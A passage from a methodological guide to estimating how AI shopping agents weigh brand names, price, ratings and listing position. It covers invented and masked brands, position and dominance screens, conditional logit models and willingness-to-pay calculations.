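Going by the differences between rows, the real product name accounts for 0.14 places in the ranking. A less-known real brand gains 0.19 places over an invented one, even though the page describes another company's product. Replacing it with a brand at least four times as popular adds 0.05 places, which is not statistically significant. The two rival brands rank on average 0.08 places below the true brand when all three carry an invented product name. That gap may be a penalty for a page that doesn't match its brand, but it isn't significant either.

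The models thus favoured names they knew, but among known names, more fame made little difference. In the same paper's survey of live AI search engines, however, brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Popular brands may earn some of those mentions with better products or a wider range, and a survey can't separate these causes from the effect of the name.

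The outcome here is a rank, so the figures don't translate directly into purchases. A product whose page moves from fourth to third place still doesn't get bought. A study of buying agents should use the same pages but record only which product the agent picks.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap with website names in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They paired search results that met the same requirements, one from a site the agent tended to prefer and one from a site it tended to avoid. They then swapped the displayed sources without changing the titles or text. In shopping tasks, the 12 models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the preferred site's name. These results are weak evidence about product brands, because a retailer's name raises different expectations from a manufacturer's. The same design would still work for brands. It shows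 each product under both names and in both positions, which cancels out any preference for the product itself or its place in the list.

### Invented names as a baseline

Researchers can use an invented brand as a reference because it can't have been in the model's training data. Chu and Hou made lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten products had the same price, rating, review count and active ingredients. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

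To create the names, Chu and Hou had GPT-4o-mini propose 30 for each category. They dropped any with more than 100 Google results and any that led one of the three models to recall specific products. This makes it unlikely that the models knew anything about the brands, but it doesn't make the names neutral. One of the remaining names, ExfoTech Systems, sounds more like an industrial supplier than a skincare brand. Chu and Hou used several invented names per category, which at least prevents one poor name from deciding the result. Their listings also gave each product its own short description, so the name wasn't the only difference.

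The 670 wins don't show whether the models were drawn to the real brand or avoided the unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue against a blanket penalty for unknown names, because an invented brand could win with a small advantage in rating and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell in a follow-up with USB cables and batteries. But a small advantage would also overcome a mild penalty, and Anker could appeal to the models more than Duracell even if all their rivals received the same penalty. Adding an obscure real brand helps separate the two explanations. In the experiment by Monaco and colleagues, even the less-known real brand clearly beat the invented one, which suggests that being unknown is a large part of the disadvantage. A conjoint study should include both obscure real brands and invented ones, because sellers of little-known brands need to know how an agent treats them, and an invented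 brand may exaggerate their disadvantage.

### Masked names

Masking removes the brand names instead of replacing them. The researcher runs the same choice sets with the names visible and hidden, and the change in each product's share of choices shows how much its name contributed. No product carries another company's brand, so the unmasked version remains an ordinary shop page. An agent may still treat a placeholder such as "Brand A" differently from an unfamiliar name, since it can tell that the brand is hidden.

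Brand names have to be masked in more than the product title. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), a test of web pages rewritten to appeal to AI systems, gives product versions neutral aliases such as Luma and Vela. It replaces the original labels in titles, metadata, links, descriptions and reviews, hides them in web addresses, and blocks navigation to unmasked pages. Song and colleagues showed why web addresses matter by hiding all source names in search results and then restoring them in two steps. Full restoration raised the average preference score of favoured sites by 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone caused more than 80% of this change.

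Models may still recognize a brand after its name is masked. When Monaco and colleagues removed every name from their target pages and asked the models to identify the brand, the models were right 38% of the time. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on recognition during the ranking task, because the question encourages the models to guess. Recognition was also unrelated to the size of the brand effect.

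*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), which deals with financial texts about companies, describes a way to test whether masking hides a company's identity. One prompt removes the identifying details, and another asks a model to name the company. If the model names it correctly, the text is paraphrased and tested again, and this cycle can repeat up to three times with stricter instructions. Those instructions also remove product types and all numbers, which on a shopping page would delete the price and rating. For a conjoint study, it is better to mask only the identifying names and report how often the model still identifies the brand.

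### Putting a price on the name

When prices are equal, an agent may choose a strong brand every time, as in Chu and Hou's first experiment, and a choice model then can't estimate a finite weight for the brand name. Buecheler and colleagues found a similar ceiling effect with sales phrases. Six of their conditions each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to reduce that share to 50% ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The method isn't specific to phrases, so a researcher could measure the same price increase for two brand names on matched products, with each name appearing equally often on each product and in each position.

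Chu and Hou paired a real brand with an invented one and made the invented one cheaper. The invented skincare brand was chosen 3.6% of the time at equal prices and 66.8% of the time at the smallest discount tested. Interpolation puts the break-even point at a discount of 7.3%, which means the known brand could charge about 7.9% more than the invented one before losing half the choices. In separate tests, the invented brand was also chosen about half the time when it had either a rating 0.075 stars higher or 1.6 times as many reviews.

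These thresholds are rough because they fall in a range where Chu and Hou collected no data, and they average over three models that behaved very differently. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, 83% of Gemini 3 Flash's and only 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure levelled off at 42.5% as the advantage grew. Within the tested range, it never chose the invented brand as often as the established one, so the average threshold of 0.075 stars doesn't describe this model. The threshold also varied by brand, at 0.13 stars against Anker's cable and 0.07 against Duracell's batteries.

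In a full conjoint design, the researcher draws the brand independently of price, rating and review count for every option. The premium for one brand over another is then the difference between their weights, converted into money using the price weight. The prices must still be plausible for the brands. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used GPT-4o as a stand-in for people buying Pampers or Huggies diapers, and based its price levels on GPT-4o's estimates of typical prices. In a side test without that context, GPT-4o tended to just compare the numbers. A researcher who pairs a luxury brand with a bargain price may similarly measure the agent's reaction to a strange listing.

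A premium in money is also easier to interpret than a statement about how much brand matters overall. Chu and Hou report that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, against 82.4% for price, rating and reviews together. Those shares depend on the levels they chose. Their strongest products ranked at or near the top and their weakest near the bottom whatever the brand, so brand could explain little of the variation. For products of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 and the invented brands 5.62. Brand would have accounted for a larger share if Chu and Hou had tested a narrower range of quality.

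### Bias or reasonable inference

A user may well want the agent to prefer a known brand. Listings rarely show how long a kettle will last or whether the company will honour its warranty, and an established name is some evidence about both. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. When two listings are otherwise identical, choosing the familiar name leaves the user no worse off, although it shuts out new companies. Chu and Hou's 670 wins are therefore weak evidence that the agents served their users badly.

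An AI's preference for certain brands is more serious when the user pays extra for it. ProMarket reports an experiment in which shoppers using conversational AI spent more than those using traditional search, without getting better value, because the AI directed their attention to established brands. Those shoppers still made the final choice, whereas an agent that buys on its own would apply its brand weights directly.

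If agents use a name to infer missing information, supplying that information should reduce the name's weight. Song and colleagues tested this with retailers. When a product's price was missing, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured retailer by saying that it was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both products, the favoured retailer's share fell from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu 3 8B, but only from 68.8% to 64.9% for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. Assumptions about price therefore explain much of Tulu's preference but little of the other two models' preferences. The remaining preference could be a bias, or an assumption about something else, such as delivery or counterfeits.

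The same test would work for product brands. Half of the cards would show only brand, price, stars and review count. The other half would add facts that the agent might otherwise infer from the brand name, with the same values for the known and the unknown brand. For a kettle, these could be the return rate, the results of an independent durability test, safety certification and the length of the warranty. If the brand premium falls from $10 on the short card to $2 on the full one, about $8 of it came from the agent using the brand as a proxy for those facts. Premiums in money are safer to compare than raw brand weights, because a longer card may also change how consistently the agent chooses.

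The remaining $2 would not prove bias, because the agent may still be inferring something the card leaves out. It can also reasonably discount an unknown company's promises, since a five-year warranty is worth little if the company closes after two years. Evidence from a testing laboratory or the shop's own return records is more useful than the seller's claims.

If agents use brands to infer what a listing leaves out, brand names should matter less for products that specifications describe well. Chu and Hou did not find this pattern. When specifications were equal, invented brands won 4.6% of skincare comparisons but only 0.8% of comparisons for cables and batteries. This is some evidence against the inference explanation, although cables and batteries can also have hidden faults.

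A model can also learn to prefer a label that predicts quality in training, then keep preferring it when the products are equally good. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products labelled with invented websites. In one condition, one website supplied the better product in 80% of 5,000 training pairs. The models then picked that website 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the user's requirements equally well. When the website had supplied the better product only half the time, they showed almost no preference.

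The same study shows how such a preference might hurt users. Agents compared pairs of items from real search results, in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the weaker item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that picked just one of the two chose the weaker item 68% of the time in the median case. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% between neutral sites. Some of this apparent bias may have another explanation, because an automated judge decided which requirements each item met from its title and a short extract. Some requirements judged unmet may only have gone unmentioned, and an agent might have assumed that a trusted site's product met them.

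A brand premium is reasonable only if the brand is that much better. An agent that pays 8% more for Duracell batteries, for example, makes a fair trade if they last at least 8% longer. Researchers can estimate the premium from the agent's choices, but they need outside data on battery life, repairs or returns to judge whether it is reasonable. Invented brands have no such data, so this comparison requires real brands, including obscure ones.

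## Running the agent and screening its answers

Once the choice sets are ready, the researcher sends them to the agent and records what it picks. Some agents return a complete set of valid answers that reveal almost nothing about price or quality, and a choice model will still produce weights from them. The researcher should therefore screen the answers before estimating anything:

1. Write a prompt that asks for a purchase without naming an attribute to favour.
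2. Fix one answer format and use it for every choice set.
3. Show every set in more than one order.
4. Save every reply, including refusals and replies that match no option.
5. Log the exact model version and its settings.
6. Check whether the agent simply follows position, and whether it picks a product that is plainly better than the rest.

### What the prompt tells the agent about the user

The prompts in ACES, the Hong Kong study and PriceBench all leave the choice open, but they differ in how they describe the user. Allouah and colleagues tell the model to act as a personal shopping assistant and find a "good" product for a typical person. Reusens and colleagues also describe an assistant, whose user relies on it to make all their decisions, but they don't indicate what the user likes or can afford. Kireyev's prompt doesn't mention a user, and the system prompt, which holds an agent's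 standing instructions, is empty.

None of these prompts is fully neutral. The word "good" may tilt the ACES agent towards quality, and "typical person" means it has to guess at average taste. PriceBench avoids both but doesn't mention that a buying agent spends someone else's money. Kireyev suggests that the models may value quality so highly partly because they are booking with "synthetic money". A prompt that mentions a user without describing them, as in the Hong Kong study, is probably the best default for comparing models. A company auditing its own agent should use the instructions it actually gives that agent.

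Formatting should not make any price or rating stand out, so Kireyev described products on plain text cards with a label for every attribute. Descriptions should also be of similar length, since extra words about one attribute can raise its weight.

### Asking for reasons before the choice

PriceBench and the Hong Kong study accept only a letter as the answer. The ACES prompt instead requires the agent to explain its choice first, stating its main criteria, how each product performed on them, and any assumptions about the user. The agent then buys by calling a function that adds the product to the cart.

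A language model's choice depends on all the text before it, including text it has just written. An agent that has compared eight products criterion by criterion may therefore choose differently from one that answers at once. Kireyev tested this by letting five models reason in free text before naming a hotel. All five then put a lower dollar value on an extra review point. GPT-5.4 Mini's figure fell from $212 to $176, GPT-5.4 Nano's from $462 to $281 and Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. The weight on the review score fell for all five models, but the weight on price rose for three and fell for two, so reasoning didn't simply make the models more sensitive to price.

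A difference between ACES and PriceBench weights may come partly from the answer format. The researcher should choose whichever format the real agent uses. Many newer models reason internally before they reply, and asking for a single letter doesn't necessarily switch that off. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which they considered too slow for shopping agents, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without their built-in reasoning. A study of current models should record whether built-in reasoning was on.

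### Recording replies and model versions

A single letter is easy to read automatically, but a longer reply may name two products or none. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as a choice and record other replies separately, because the way they are counted can greatly change the results. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) allows models to reject the options or abstain. In one test, Claude Opus picked an option in 133 of 188 presentations, and 84 of its picks matched the reference answer, which is 63% of its picks but 45% of all presentations.

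Missing answers can also distort the weights if they are more common on certain kinds of page. For example, if an agent often gave no usable answer when every product was expensive, its estimated weights would mostly reflect its choices among cheap products. The main ACES estimates use 3,953 of the 4,000 planned choice sets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3,931 for GPT-4.1 and 3,756 for Claude Sonnet 4. A quick check is to compare the prices and ratings in the missing sets with those in the rest.

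The log should record the exact version of each model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as Reusens and colleagues do. For Gemini-3.1-Pro they could give only a preview label and the month of its last update, which makes the result harder to reproduce. Preview versions can also disappear. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official release, and the model's choices shifted from slightly favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. The log should also include the date, temperature, full prompt, order of the options and unedited reply.

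### Screening for position

An agent that picks the first of two hotels may prefer that hotel or the first slot, and only a second run with the hotels swapped can show which. Kireyev and Reusens and colleagues ran every choice set in both orders. ACES shows eight products, which have 40,320 possible orders, so it shuffles them at random for each set.

Kireyev summarises the result as a first-shown rate. For pairs, this is the share of answers that pick the hotel listed first, counted over both orders. For triples, Kireyev selects two of the three hotels in advance and counts how often the model chose whichever of them was listed earlier, ignoring answers that chose the third hotel. A model that always picks the first hotel listed scores 100%, while one that picks the same hotel after every swap scores 50%, because that hotel is listed first in only one of the two orders.

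Kireyev calls a model position-locked if its rate of choosing a given position falls outside a preset band of 15% to 85%. At temperature 0, five of the 28 models were position-locked. Llama 3.2 1B scored 100%, Mistral 7B 99.5%, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both 88.2%. All five gave a valid answer to every pair, so a check for unreadable replies would have missed the problem. Whoever sets the order of the listings would control nearly all of these models' bookings.

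The exact cutoff made no difference here, since no model scored between 80.7% and 88.2%, but the band is more lenient than it looks. When each pair appears in both orders,

$$\text{first-shown rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f - l}{2}$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the first slot both times, and $l$ is the share in which it picks the last slot both times. At a rate of 85%, $f - l$ is 0.70. A model can therefore pass even though it picks the first slot in both orders for 70% of the pairs. Mistral-Nemo 12B, at 80.7%, came close to this limit. It may still weigh the attributes when one hotel is much better and fall back on position when the two are close, which the choice model can handle by including a term for position.

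An agent that chose at random would also score about 50%, so a rate near 50% doesn't prove engagement either. Gemma3 1B and Phi-2 2.7B passed the position screen, but the attributes explained almost none of their choices. Their pseudo-R² values were 0.03 and 0.01, respectively. Pseudo-R² is a measure of fit that is 0 when the attributes explain nothing and approaches 1 when they explain every choice.

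The researcher can catch such cases by also reporting how often the same product wins in both orders. This share is 100% for an agent that ignores position, about 50% for one that chooses at random, and 0% for one that always picks the same position.

Kireyev also checked whether temperature 0 had caused the locks. At that setting a model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference for the first slot could decide every choice. At temperature 0.7, which adds randomness, four of the five models still chose the first hotel between 89.2% and 99.3% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52.2%, but its choices had become close to random. Its pseudo-R² was only 0.031, compared with 0.114 and 0.280 for two unlocked models under the same settings.

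Whether a model locks onto a position also depends on the task. Reusens and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first of two rooms, but in PriceBench it chose the first-shown option at most 66% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, which Kireyev classed as locked, was less rigid when choosing from a list of five hotels. It chose the first one 61.2% of the time, against 20% by chance, and its price weight was −1.81 instead of about −0.55. The researcher should therefore repeat the position screen whenever the prompt, the product category or the number of options changes.

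Large models can pass screening and still favour an option because of its position. In the Hong Kong study, the choice model includes a constant for the second room, which measures how much its position alone counts for or against it. In the original order, this constant was −1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.42 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Dividing each constant by the model's price weight gives the value of being listed first in money, which was about HK$960 for Llama in one order and HK$660 in the other, but only about HK$100 and HK$150 for Gemini. Gemini's values are smaller despite its larger constant because it reacted far more strongly to price. By the same calculation, GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room, by about HK$20 and HK$130.

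In both hotel studies, the first option is always labelled A, even after the swap, so the results can't show whether a model favours the first position or the letter A. The distinction doesn't matter for removing the bias from the weights, but a platform that wants to know how page layout affects agents would need to vary the labels separately. Position effects are more complicated on a page with rows and columns, and they differ between models.

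### Screening with a plainly better product

An agent that responds to more than a product's position may still overlook small differences between products. Allouah and colleagues measured this with their pages of eight near-identical products, without telling the agent which attribute to prioritise. The table gives the failure rates for the seven models they tested. An agent picking at random from the eight would fail 87.5% of the time.

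| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These failure rates come from the paper's detailed tables, which give 15.1% for GPT-4.1 on the rating test, while the introduction gives 16%. Allouah and colleagues conclude that newer releases make fewer errors. This is mostly true for price, but on ratings Claude Sonnet 4 failed about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

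They also report that errors fall further when all eight products have different values. Their tables support this for ratings but not consistently for prices. When prices varied randomly with a standard deviation of $0.30, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 12.6%, more than either did when only one product was discounted, by 1%. These mistakes cost little, because the two cheapest of eight such prices are only about 17 cents apart on average. When the standard deviation is 20% of the average price, that gap is about 11% of the average price. Claude Sonnet 4 still failed 4.3% of the time under those conditions, though it made no errors when only one product was discounted, by 10%.

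The researchers read the explanations that came with the failures. In some, the model treated all eight products as identical, mostly when the discount was only 1%. In others, it identified the best product but bought a different one without giving a reason. Some models justified their choice by citing a possible "display error", a preference for the "standard" price or an insignificant difference.

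These explanations call for different responses. If the agent didn't notice the difference, the problem may be how it reads the page, since the ACES agent works from a screenshot. The researcher can rerun the test through a headless interface, which supplies the same product data as text, and see whether the failures disappear. If the agent noticed the low price and distrusted it, that distrust is part of how it shops, and the price weight should reflect it.

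Tests with explicit instructions also help tell these cases apart. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a product within a budget, in a given colour or from a given brand, GPT-4o never failed. It could evidently find details when the task required them, so its 71.7% failure rate on ratings probably doesn't mean it was generally unable to read the listings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 picked the wrong colour 13.5% of the time, which is a reason to doubt its other answers too.

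A failed dominance test is less damaging than a position lock. An agent that misses a 1% discount can still respond sensibly to larger differences, and the choice model treats the occasional miss as noise. Allouah and colleagues estimated weights for Claude Sonnet 4 despite its failures on ratings. That would be harder to justify for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ignored a 10% discount on otherwise identical products almost a third of the time. Some designs already contain a rougher version of this test. About 45 of the Hong Kong pairs include a dominated room, and the researcher can count how often the agent picks it.

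Allouah and colleagues have since extended their study to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Their poster on this work covers market shares, choice behaviour and sellers' responses, but gives no failure rates for these tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on ratings, which is a good reason not to assume that newer models pass.

ACES shows everything the agent needs on one page, but a real shop may show the pack size or delivery cost only after a click. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models chose the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. An agent that skips those details can look indifferent to them, so a study on a live site should also log which pages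 the agent opened.

### Temperature and repeated questions

Temperature sets how much chance enters a model's choice of each word. Because a model at temperature 0 almost always repeats its answer, asking again can create false precision. If a researcher asks about the same 240 pairs ten times at temperature 0 and enters all 2,400 answers as separate observations, the reported standard errors will be about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10), although the researcher has learned almost nothing new. The variation has to come from new combinations of price, rating and other attributes, such as those Kireyev draws each time a pair of hotels reappears.

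Repetition is informative at a higher temperature, because an agent that picks the same room in all ten runs has a clearer preference than one that picks it in six. Reusens and colleagues ran their pairs ten times at temperature 0.7, in both orders, and estimated willingness to pay separately for each run. The estimates varied most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and the temperature-0 results were generally representative of them. All ten runs used the same 240 pairs, so they couldn't make up for comparisons missing from the design. With a fixed number of questions, it is usually better to ask about new pairs than to repeat old ones.

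Outside researchers usually can't set the temperature of consumer services, so they need to repeat questions to measure the ordinary variation in answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares repeated answers to identical shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview. Repeated answers differed in whether they named any brand or product for only 11% to 13% of the questions, but in whether they called a product the best for 27% to 40%. ChatGPT's recommended products varied between repeats about as much as they differed from AI Overview's. A researcher who changed a price once and saw a different recommendation couldn't tell whether the price had caused it.

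Temperature 0 isn't always available through a developer interface either. Reusens and colleagues excluded the GPT-5 family because it didn't support that setting, although Kireyev lists three GPT-5.4 models among those run at temperature 0. Where the setting is missing, the researcher can use the default temperature and give the agent more choice sets, asking about each one once. The weights may not match those from temperature 0. When Kireyev raised the temperature to 0.7, Gemma3 4B's price weight went from −1.33 to −2.51, while Qwen3 4B's moved only from −1.59 to −1.42.

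## From choices to weights and willingness to pay

After screening, the data file has one row for every option the agent saw. Each row gives the option's price, rating, review count, badges and position, and whether the agent picked it. A choice model estimates the weights from these rows. ACES, PriceBench and the Hong Kong study all use a form of the conditional logit.

### The conditional logit

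In ACES, the systematic utility of product $j$ in choice set $i$ is

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}}\, \text{tag}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

The position term $x_{ij}$ has four entries that equal 1 or 0, one for the top row and one for each of the first three columns. The row weight therefore measures the top row's advantage over the bottom row, and each column weight measures that column's advantage over the fourth. The next term adds a weight for each badge the product carries. Price and review count enter as logarithms, so a 10% price increase lowers a product's utility by the same amount at $5 as at $500. The rating enters unchanged, so an increase from 3.5 to 3.6 stars counts as much as one from 4.7 to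 4.8.

The last term, $\theta_j$, is the product fixed effect. Toothpastes never compete with washing machines in these choice sets, so each fixed effect compares a product only with a reference product in its own category. With one reference product in each of the eight categories, the 64 products need 56 fixed effects. A product the agent never bought would need a fixed effect of minus infinity, which is probably why the estimates of Allouah and colleagues use only 6.4 to 6.9 products per choice set on average, although every page showed eight. The remaining weights are the same for all categories, so if a tenth of a star matters more for washing machines than for toothpaste, the rating weight is a blend of the two.

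When the random errors added to $V$ are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Type I extreme value distribution), the probability of picking product $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

where the sum runs over all the products in the set.

Maximum likelihood finds the weights that make the agent's actual choices most probable. Suppose an agent sees ten pairs of products that differ only in rating, by 0.1 stars, and picks the higher-rated one eight times. A rating weight of zero gives each pick a probability of 50% and the sequence a probability of about 0.001. If the agent has an 80% chance of picking the higher-rated product each time, the sequence's probability rises to about 0.007, its maximum. An 80% chance requires a utility difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for 0.1 stars, so the estimated weight is 13.9 per star.

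With several attributes, software starts from a guess and adjusts all the weights together until no small change makes the observed choices more probable. In a conditional logit, the probability of those choices has only one peak, so the search can't settle on a second-best answer. At the peak, the predicted average rating of the products the agent buys equals the actual average, and the same is true of every other term in the formula.

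When there are only two options, the formula simplifies to a logistic regression on the differences between them. This is the form that Kireyev fits to the hotel pairs:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}, \qquad V_A - V_B = c + f(p_A) - f(p_B) + (x_A - x_B)^{\top}\gamma$$

Here $f(p)$ is the utility of price $p$, $x$ contains the other attributes and $\gamma$ contains their weights. Anything the two hotels share cancels out. The constant $c$ captures any general tendency to pick the hotel listed first.

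Task 113 shows how the formula can predict different hotel choices for two models. The voco costs $148 and has a score of 8.0, and the Kimpton costs $281 and has a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4's weight on log price is −7.02, and its published willingness to pay implies a weight of about 3.0 per review point. The voco's lower price therefore adds 7.02 × ln(281/148) = 4.5 to its advantage, and its lower score subtracts 0.6. Phi-4 Mini has a similar review weight, about 3.3, but a price weight of just −0.76, so the lower price adds 0.49 and the lower score subtracts 0.65. Based on these two attributes alone, GPT-5.4 has a 98% chance of choosing the voco, and Phi-4 Mini has a 46% chance. GPT-5.4 did choose the voco and Phi-4 Mini chose the Kimpton, although this calculation leaves out the Kimpton's extra star and the review counts.

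### From weights to price headroom

The table gives the price, rating and review weights that Allouah and colleagues estimated with their default prompt, with standard errors in parentheses. The position and badge weights come from the same fit. The lower rows convert the weights into price headroom, the percentage by which a seller could raise the price before the increase cancels the benefit of an improvement.

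| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on log price | −1.623 (0.079) | −1.612 (0.083) | −2.190 (0.080) |
| Weight on rating, per star | 4.913 (0.218) | 8.300 (0.269) | 5.388 (0.218) |
| Weight on log review count | 0.415 (0.023) | 0.739 (0.026) | 0.501 (0.023) |
| Headroom for 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Headroom for twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
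| Price cut that offsets 0.1 fewer stars | 26% | 40% | 22% |

To derive the headroom, suppose the rating rises by $\Delta$ while the seller multiplies the price by $\lambda$. The rating adds $\beta_{\text{rating}}\Delta$ to the utility, and the price adds $\beta_{\text{price}} \ln \lambda$, which is negative. The two cancel when

$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta_{\text{rating}}\,\Delta}{\beta_{\text{price}}}\right)$$

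For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.4913 to a product's utility. Dividing by 1.623, the size of the coefficient on log price, gives 0.303, and exp(0.303) is 1.35. A $50 product that gains 0.1 stars could therefore cost 35% more, about $68, and sell as well as before. The same calculation gives a 67% increase for GPT-4.1 (exp(0.830/1.612) = 1.67) and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (exp(0.5388/2.190) = 1.28).

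If the headroom is $h$, a lower-rated rival at the same price would have to cut its price by $h/(1+h)$ to compete on equal terms. With GPT-4.1, the headroom for an extra 0.1 stars is 67%, so a $100 product that gains 0.1 stars can go up to $167. A rival that also charges $167 but lacks the extra 0.1 stars would have to drop to $100, a cut of 40%. A 67% cut would bring its price down to $55, far lower than necessary.

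Headroom compounds quickly as the rating increase grows. With GPT-4.1's weights, an extra half star would let the seller multiply the price by 13, but ACES rarely changed a price by more than a factor of two, so its data don't support that figure. The 0.1-star figure is safer because it stays within the range of the experiment.

To predict sales, the researcher needs the change in choice probability instead. If a product's current probability is $\pi$ and an attribute with weight $\beta_z$ changes by $\Delta z$, the new probability is

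$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\, e^{\beta_z \Delta z}}{1 - \pi + \pi\, e^{\beta_z \Delta z}}$$

If a product that wins 10% of choices gains 0.1 stars, its share rises to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain depends on the starting share. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same improvement adds 12 percentage points for a product at 50% but fewer than 4 for one at 90%. The price headroom is 35% in every case.

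The formula also assumes that an improved product takes sales from its rivals in proportion to their shares. In the Claude example, every rival keeps 94% of its previous sales, but a near copy of the improved product would probably keep less.

For a product with a small share, the weight on log price is also the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. Allouah and colleagues note that their range of −1.6 to −2.2 is broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. The elasticity equals the weight times $1 - \pi$, so it shrinks as the product's share $\pi$ grows. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 already chooses half the time has an elasticity of only about −0.8.

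### From weights to money

A company deciding on a room upgrade or a better warranty usually wants an amount in dollars. If price enters the model in dollars, with weight $\beta_p$, the willingness to pay for an improvement of $\Delta$ in attribute $k$ is

$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_k\,\Delta}{\beta_p}$$

and is the same at every price. If price enters as a logarithm, the amount depends on the starting price $p$:

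$$\text{WTP} = p\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta_k\,\Delta}{\beta_{\ln p}}\right) - 1\right]$$

PriceBench uses a simpler version for log price. Kireyev divides the weight on the review score by the size of the price weight and multiplies by $250, a typical nightly rate. The result is the rate at which the agent trades price for a very small improvement in review score, scaled up to a whole point. A different reference rate would change every model's figure by the same factor, so the models' ranking would stay the same.

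The simple and exact formulas give almost the same result for small improvements, but a whole review point is a large improvement for some models. GPT-5.4's simple figure is $107. Under the exact formula, a $250 hotel that gained a point could charge $134 more, and one that lost a point would have to charge $87 less. For Phi-4 Mini, the simple figure is $1,071, while the exact increase would be about $17,900 a night. No hotel in the pool costs more than $1,650. Neither number describes a booking that Phi-4 Mini could make, and the $1,071 is best read as a sign that price has little effect on this model's choices.

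The difference matters when comparing studies. ACES uses the exact formula, and its 67% for GPT-4.1 would be 51% under PriceBench's method. ACES also uses a five-star rating scale and PriceBench a ten-point one, so a tenth of a star is a bigger improvement than a tenth of a review point.

Reusens and colleagues need an additional step because they standardise the attributes before fitting the model, dividing each by its standard deviation. Their price weight therefore describes the effect of one standard deviation of price, not of one Hong Kong dollar. To undo this, they rescale the ratio:

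$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k\,\sigma_{\text{price}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}\,\sigma_k}$$

The printed formula omits the minus sign, but the reported amounts are positive, as they should be for a desirable feature. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the standardised weights are 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. Each of the five prices appears equally often, which gives a standard deviation of HK$566. Half of the rooms have club access, so the standard deviation for club access is 0.5. Willingness to pay for club access is therefore (9.94 × 566) / (13.25 × 0.5), or about HK$849. Without the rescaling, the result would be 0.75, which isn't an amount of money.

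A willingness-to-pay figure also depends on the attribute's unit. Gemini's HK$10.65 for "floor" is the value of one storey, but the levels are eight storeys apart, so moving from the 10th to the 18th floor is worth about HK$85.

### The shape of the price response

The linear and logarithmic forms predict different effects for the same discount. With a linear form, $20 off has the same effect on a $100 room as on an $800 room. With a log form, it has almost nine times as much effect on the $100 room, because it is a far larger share of the price. A seller who assumes the wrong form may discount the wrong rooms.

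Kireyev fitted the linear and log forms to the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices and compared them using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Both forms have a single price weight, so the penalty is the same and the comparison depends only on which form makes the actual choices more probable. The linear form fitted better for ten models, the log form for ten, and one was a tie. The linear form tended to fit better for the most price-sensitive models.

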